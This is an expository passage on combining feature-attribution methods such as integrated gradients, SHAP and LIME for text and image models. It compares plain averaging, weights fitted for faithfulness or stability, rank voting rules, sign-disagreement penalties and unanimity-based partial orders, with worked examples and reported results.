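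Defenders of averaging can reply that the mean is useful even when the methods disagree. In Rieger and Hansen's formula, the more the methods disagree, the further the mean's error falls below their average error. If one thermometer reads 18 degrees and another 22, 20 is a sensible estimate even though neither shows it.

This reply works if the scores are noisy measurements of one quantity on a common scale, like thermometer readings. SHAP and LIME scores may not meet this condition. A SHAP score is a share of the output, while Pratama and Tseng's LIME scores are the coefficients of a linear model fitted to nearby cases. The formula still holds if the scores are rescaled, but the "true" scores must then be on the new scale too, and there is no way to tell which scale that should be.

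Their evidence of disagreement is also weaker than it seems. With only eight inputs, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with anything from no agreement to strong agreement. They computed the SHAP scores on 100 applicants and the LIME scores on 50, which could account for some of the difference. They studied only one dataset, which contained loan applications rather than text.

A user can easily check whether this objection applies by averaging the scores under two or three reasonable rescaling rules and comparing the top words. If the top words change, the user should not rely on the ranking, because it depends on the rule.

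### Averaging on text

No published study of text appears to average IG, DIG and SIG. The case for doing so rests on the general formula, which shows only that the averaged scores beat the average method, and on experiments with images. Those results may not apply here, because the methods that did best on photographs, such as Grad-CAM, are quite different from one another, while IG, DIG and SIG are closely related.

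Researchers who work with text more often pick one method, as in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, or run several and report the results separately, as in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025). The second paper used IG to show that the words that help a language model's activations match recordings of brain activity are largely different from the words that help the model predict the next word. The researchers then repeated the analysis with gradient times input and with SmoothGrad, and with each method they found almost no overlap between the highest-scored words for the two purposes.

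This takes as many model runs as averaging, but it avoids choosing a rescaling rule and keeps any conflict between the methods visible. Its drawback is that it tests a general finding and doesn't produce a single list of scores. A lender who has to tell an applicant which words counted against them needs one list, and would have to choose between the methods if their results conflicted.

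## Weighted and rank-based alternatives to the plain average

A lender who needs one list of scores can give some methods more weight than others. Researchers have chosen weights to suit some measure of quality, combined the methods' rankings instead of their scores, and lowered the scores of inputs on which the methods disagree. They tested these rules on images and tabular data, so the results are only indirect evidence about text.

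### Weights that make the scores stable

If a small change to an input doesn't change the prediction, it should change the attribution only slightly. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure this with average sensitivity, the average distance between an input's attribution scores and those of nearby inputs with the same prediction. To lower it, they combine the scores from two methods with weights w and 1 − w.

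Suppose that moving to a nearby input changes the first method's scores by d₁ and the second's by d₂. The mixed scores then change by w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂, and the triangle inequality gives

‖w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂‖ ≤ w ‖d₁‖ + (1 − w) ‖d₂‖

The mix's sensitivity, averaged over nearby inputs, is therefore at most the weighted average of the two methods' sensitivities. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the mix is "at most as sensitive as any of the explanation functions taken alone". This doesn't follow, because a weighted average can be larger than the smaller of the two values it averages. If a word's score rises by 0.1 under one method and by 0.3 under the other, it rises by 0.2 under an equal mix, twice as much as under the first method.

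They then choose the weight that minimizes an upper bound on the sensitivity, which puts all the weight on the more stable method. But the true sensitivity can be lower for a mixture of the two. For example, if the two changes are 0.1 and −0.3, weights of ¾ and ¼ cancel them exactly. The best weights can never do worse than the best single method, because giving that method all the weight is one of the options.

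Stable scores are not necessarily faithful, since a method that gave every text the same scores would have a sensitivity of zero. On hospital records used to predict sepsis, DeepLIFT was the most sensitive of six methods (0.111) and SHAP the least (0.005). One faithfulness test on the same data correlates the scores of ten inputs with the change in output when those inputs are set to zero. DeepLIFT did best on this test (0.84) and SHAP did worst (0.31), so weights chosen for stability alone would have favored SHAP despite its low score.

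Averaging can also make an attribution harder to read. If one method gives two inputs scores of −1 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 1, each method gives only one input a nonzero score, but their mean, −½ and ½, gives both inputs one. Bhatt and colleagues measure this with the entropy of the scores' absolute values, which is lowest when only one input has a nonzero score. For one handwritten digit, the lowest entropy from any single method was 3.69, and they found a mix of several methods that reduced it to 3.21. They don't report whether this simpler attribution was as faithful.

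### Weights fitted to each prediction

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, compute new weights for every prediction. Their measure of faithfulness is infidelity. It removes a random part of the input and compares the total score of that part with the change in output. The average squared gap between the two is the infidelity, so lower is better. The weights come from four steps:

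1. Remove m random parts of the input, one at a time, and record the change in output for each.
2. For every method i and removal j, compute the gap rᵢⱼ, which is the total score of the removed part minus the change in output.
3. For every pair of methods i and k, compute Mᵢₖ = (1/m) × Σⱼ rᵢⱼ rₖⱼ.
4. Find the weights ω that minimize Σᵢ Σₖ ωᵢ ωₖ Mᵢₖ, where no weight is negative and all add up to 1.

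Because the weights add up to 1, the mix's gap for each removal is the weighted average of the methods' gaps, and the sum in step 4 is the mix's infidelity. Minimizing this sum is a quadratic problem with a single lowest value, which standard software finds quickly. The same steps can choose weights for stability if the gaps are replaced with the change in each method's scores under small random noise.

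"Not good" has only three possible removals. The table gives the gaps for the raw scores of IG (−1 and 0), SIG (−2 and −1) and the path that stands in for DIG (−2 and 1):

| Words removed | Change in output | Gap: IG | SIG | DIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not" | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Infidelity | | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The best weights are ⅔ for IG, ⅓ for SIG and 0 for DIG. The weighted average gives scores of −1.33 for "not" and −0.33 for "good". Its infidelity is 0.44, compared with 0.52 for the plain mean of all three.

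These weights depend entirely on which removals the test includes. If the test removed only single words, SIG's gaps would be zero on any text, because exact SIG scores are leave-one-out scores, and SIG would get all the weight. If the test removed only both words together, SIG would get no weight. Fitted weights therefore reflect the metric's flaws, including its bias toward methods that resemble it and its use of broken sentences.

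### What "provably better" covers

The first of Decker and colleagues' two theorems is a weighted version of Rieger and Hansen's formula, so it compares the mix only with the weighted average performance of the methods. The optimization gives a stronger guarantee, since a mix with the ideal weights does at least as well as any single method on the metric used for fitting.

The second theorem covers weights estimated from m random samples. With k methods, the estimated weights are worse than the ideal ones by at most

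C × √(4 log(16k/δ) / m)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The constant C is at least five times the largest squared error that any of the methods can have. With the seven methods and 50 samples of the main experiments, and δ = 0.05, the bound is at least 3.9 times that largest error. No mix can be that bad, so the bound is true but rules out nothing. It would need more than 770 samples to say anything at all.

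The practical case therefore rests on the experiments. They used 500 photographs, 50 samples to fit the weights and 200 new ones to measure infidelity:

| Network | IG | Best single method | Plain mean | Fitted for faithfulness | Fitted for stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet121 | 2.913 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 | 2.678 |
| ResNet18 | 3.371 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 | 2.956 |
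| MobileNetV2 | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.483 |
| DeiT | 0.507 | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 | 0.407 |
| Swin-T | 0.444 | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.366 |

An average with weights fitted for faithfulness beat every individual method on all five networks, so 50 samples were enough in practice. The plain mean always did worse than the best individual method. An average with weights fitted for stability did slightly worse than the plain mean on the first three networks.

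On a different faithfulness test, however, the weights fitted to infidelity did slightly worse than the plain mean. Decker and colleagues replaced the top-scored pixels with values estimated from the surrounding ones and measured the fall in ResNet18's confidence. Averaged over nine amounts of removal, the change was −9.50 for the infidelity weights and −9.57 for the plain mean, where lower is better. Two of the seven single methods did better than both, and the weights fitted for stability did best, at −10.37.

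Applying this to text would raise another difficulty, because Decker and colleagues take absolute values and divide each method's scores by the largest before mixing. For "not good", SIG's scores of −2 and −1 would become 1 and 0.5, and so would DIG's scores of −2 and 1. The two methods would then seem to agree perfectly, although they give "good" opposite signs. The quadratic problem can be solved just as well with signed scores, as in the example above.

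The fitted weights also varied so much between images and networks that nobody could fit them once and reuse them. Fitting for faithfulness took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per image, while fitting for stability took 8 to 37 seconds because every attribution method has to run again on each noisy copy of the image.

### Subtracting the disagreement

Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, combine the scores of seven methods using formulas from Bayesian optimization. Bayesian optimization looks for the best settings of a system by trying them one after another, and decides what to try next with a formula that combines a predicted value with its uncertainty. Mahlau and Nolde apply each of several such formulas once to every pixel, using the mean and standard deviation of the seven scores, and do not search for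 weights.

The best was the simplest:

score = mean − ½ × standard deviation

A pixel on which the methods disagree thus loses part of its score. The main test adds pixels to a noise image in order of their scores and measures how quickly the network recognizes the object, with higher values meaning faster recognition. The formula raised the result from 0.381 for the plain mean to 0.390 on ImageNet photographs, and from 0.674 to 0.680 on traffic signs. When pixels were removed instead of added, the formula made practically no difference on ImageNet and gave a small gain on traffic signs. Mahlau and Nolde chose the factor of ½ on ImageNet and kept it for the traffic signs, so the traffic-sign result is more convincing. The more elaborate formulas all did worse than the plain mean on the main test.

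The formula would need to change for signed word scores. With unit-length scores for "not good", the mean for "good" is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.37, so the formula gives −0.18. The disagreement would make "good" look like a negative word. Moving each mean towards zero by half the standard deviation, and stopping at zero, would avoid this.

### Combining rankings

Ranking the words before combining the methods removes the need for a common scale. Each method's ranking becomes a ballot, and a voting rule combines the ballots. Suppose three of five methods rank "superb" first, "moving" second and "acting" third, and the other two rank "moving" first, "acting" second and "superb" third.

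- **Borda count** gives a word two points for each first place and one for each second place. "Moving" gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, "superb" gets 3 × 2 = 6 and "acting" gets 2.
- **Reciprocal rank fusion** adds up 1/(c + rank) over the methods, where c is usually 60. "Moving" gets 3/62 + 2/61 = 0.0812, and "superb" gets 3/61 + 2/63 = 0.0809. With c = 0, "superb" would win by 3.67 to 3.50.
- **Kemeny–Young** picks the order that reverses the fewest pairs, counted over all the ballots. "Superb, moving, acting" reverses two pairs on each of two ballots, or four in all. "Moving, superb, acting" reverses five, so the first order wins.
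- **The Schulze method** compares words in pairs. "Superb" beats each of the others by three ballots to two, so it comes first. If the pairwise results form a circle, the method compares chains of wins by their weakest link.

Two rules therefore put "moving" first and two put "superb" first. Bhatt and colleagues connect Kemeny–Young to ordinary averaging, since both minimize a total distance to the methods' results. The mean minimizes the total squared distance to the methods' scores, and the Kemeny–Young order minimizes the total number of pairs it orders differently from their rankings.

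Ranking solves the rescaling problem that Pratama and Tseng raised, since multiplying a method's scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. But it discards the size of the gaps between scores, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.10 can count the same as the gap between 0.002 and 0.001. Most words in a long text may score close to zero, so much of a full ranking may be numerical noise. Ranking only the top few words reduces this problem.

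In their 2026 conference paper *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues compared the four rules with a plain average. They combined ten methods, including IG, and ranked image patches by importance. The table gives the fidelity score (lower is better) after masking the top 20 patches, for ResNet-18 on photographs (ImageNet) and pictures of skin conditions (DermaMNIST).

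| Combination | ImageNet: all ten methods | Filtered | DermaMNIST: all ten methods | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single method | 0.34 | – | 0.52 | – |
| Plain average | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Voting over all ten methods never beat the best single method on ImageNet, and on DermaMNIST only Borda and Kemeny–Young did so, by 0.01. The filter made the difference. It rests on a theory that each method's ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking π*, with probability

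P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ × d(π, π*))

where d is the distance between the two rankings and γ sets how quickly larger errors become rarer. Xu and colleagues keep only a set of top explanations whose distances fit this pattern. Nobody knows the true ranking, so they measure the distances from the combined ranking instead.

After filtering, every rule beat the best single method on fidelity. On a second ImageNet measure, based on whether masking changes the prediction, the best single method still led with 0.34, against 0.37 to 0.43 for the filtered votes (lower is better). It is also unclear how much the voting contributed, because dropping bad explanations would probably help a plain average too, and the results include no filtered average. The filter also cannot detect an error that all the remaining methods share, because their rankings would lie close to a combined ranking with the same error.

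### Marking down disputed signs

Opposite signs can cancel in a mean, as they did for "good" in "not good". Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, propose a rule that keeps such inputs but moves them down the list. It ranks inputs by absolute score, with 1 for the most important, and computes

combined rank = (Σ rank × weight / Σ weight) × (1 + 0.15n)

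where the sums run over the methods and n is the number of methods that disagree on the sign. The inputs are then sorted from the lowest combined rank to the highest.

With equal weights, an input ranked third by all three methods has a combined rank of 3. If one method gives it the opposite sign, its combined rank becomes 3 × 1.15 = 3.45. It then falls below an input with ranks of 4, 4 and 2, which average 3.33, if all three methods agree on that input's sign. The actual weights are larger for scores near zero, which moves unimportant inputs further down the ranking. As written, the weight formula divides by the square root of the score's absolute value, so it is undefined when a score is exactly zero, like IG's score for "good" in "not good".

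Vascotto and colleagues combined IG, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. On eight tabular datasets, they measured how often the ranking stayed nearly the same when the input changed slightly. Their rule gave more stable cases than the plain mean on three datasets (79 percent against 54 on ocean data, for example) and fewer on four (8 percent against 57 on white wine, for example). On the eighth, neither method gave any. The study didn't test faithfulness. The results give no clear reason to prefer the rule to a plain mean, though counting sign disagreements is still a useful warning.

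### Reporting only what the methods agree on

Instead of merging the scores, a user can report each method separately, or list only the comparisons on which all the methods agree.

The second option comes from research on disagreement between models. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) keep the attribution method fixed and vary the model, because many models can fit the same data about equally well. In one demonstration, they trained five networks on data from a known formula in which inputs x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable. At the chosen point, x₂ had the higher SHAP score in four networks, and x₁ had the higher score in one. Averaging the scores put x₂ first, by 4.65 to 3.90, as did averaging the ranks. Yet the network with the higher score for x₁ had the second-lowest test error of the five.

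Laberge and colleagues instead report only what all the models agree on. They drop an input if the models disagree on the sign of its score, and rank one input above another only if its score is larger in every model. The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Here they ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, did not rank those two against each other, and dropped x₄, which played no part in the formula.

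The same rules can be applied to several methods on one model. Here are some made-up scores for four words of a review:

| | "superb" | "acting" | "thin" | "but" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| DIG | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| SIG | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.37 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The mean for "acting" is only 0.03 larger in size than the mean for "thin", and the standard deviations make it doubtful that "acting" mattered more. But the standard deviations don't show which comparisons are reliable. "Superb" and "acting" have the same standard deviation, even though "superb" scores higher under every method.

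In the partial order, "superb" and "acting" raised the output, "thin" lowered it, and "superb" had a larger effect than either of the other two. The order doesn't rank "acting" against "thin", because SIG reverses their order, and it leaves out "but". It also doesn't show how large the effects are, so a reader can't tell whether "superb" mattered twice as much as "acting" or ten times as much.

Laberge and colleagues prove that every ranking in their partial order also holds after averaging the scores or the ranks. The same reasoning applies to attribution methods. If all methods agree on the sign of each of two words' scores and give the first word the larger score, the first word also has the larger mean, even if each method's scores are first divided by a different positive number. The partial order's conclusions therefore don't depend on the divisors.

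Requiring unanimity is harder to justify for attribution methods than for models, though. Laberge and colleagues admit every model whose error is below a chosen limit, but there is no comparable test for attribution methods. Adding one method with random scores would remove most of the statements that all the methods agree on, while using three closely related methods would produce many statements that rest on shared assumptions.

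The dropped words also need their own list. For "not good", the partial order of IG, DIG and SIG shows only that "not" lowered the output. It omits "good" because the methods give it conflicting signs, and without a note saying so, a reader might assume that no method gave it any weight.
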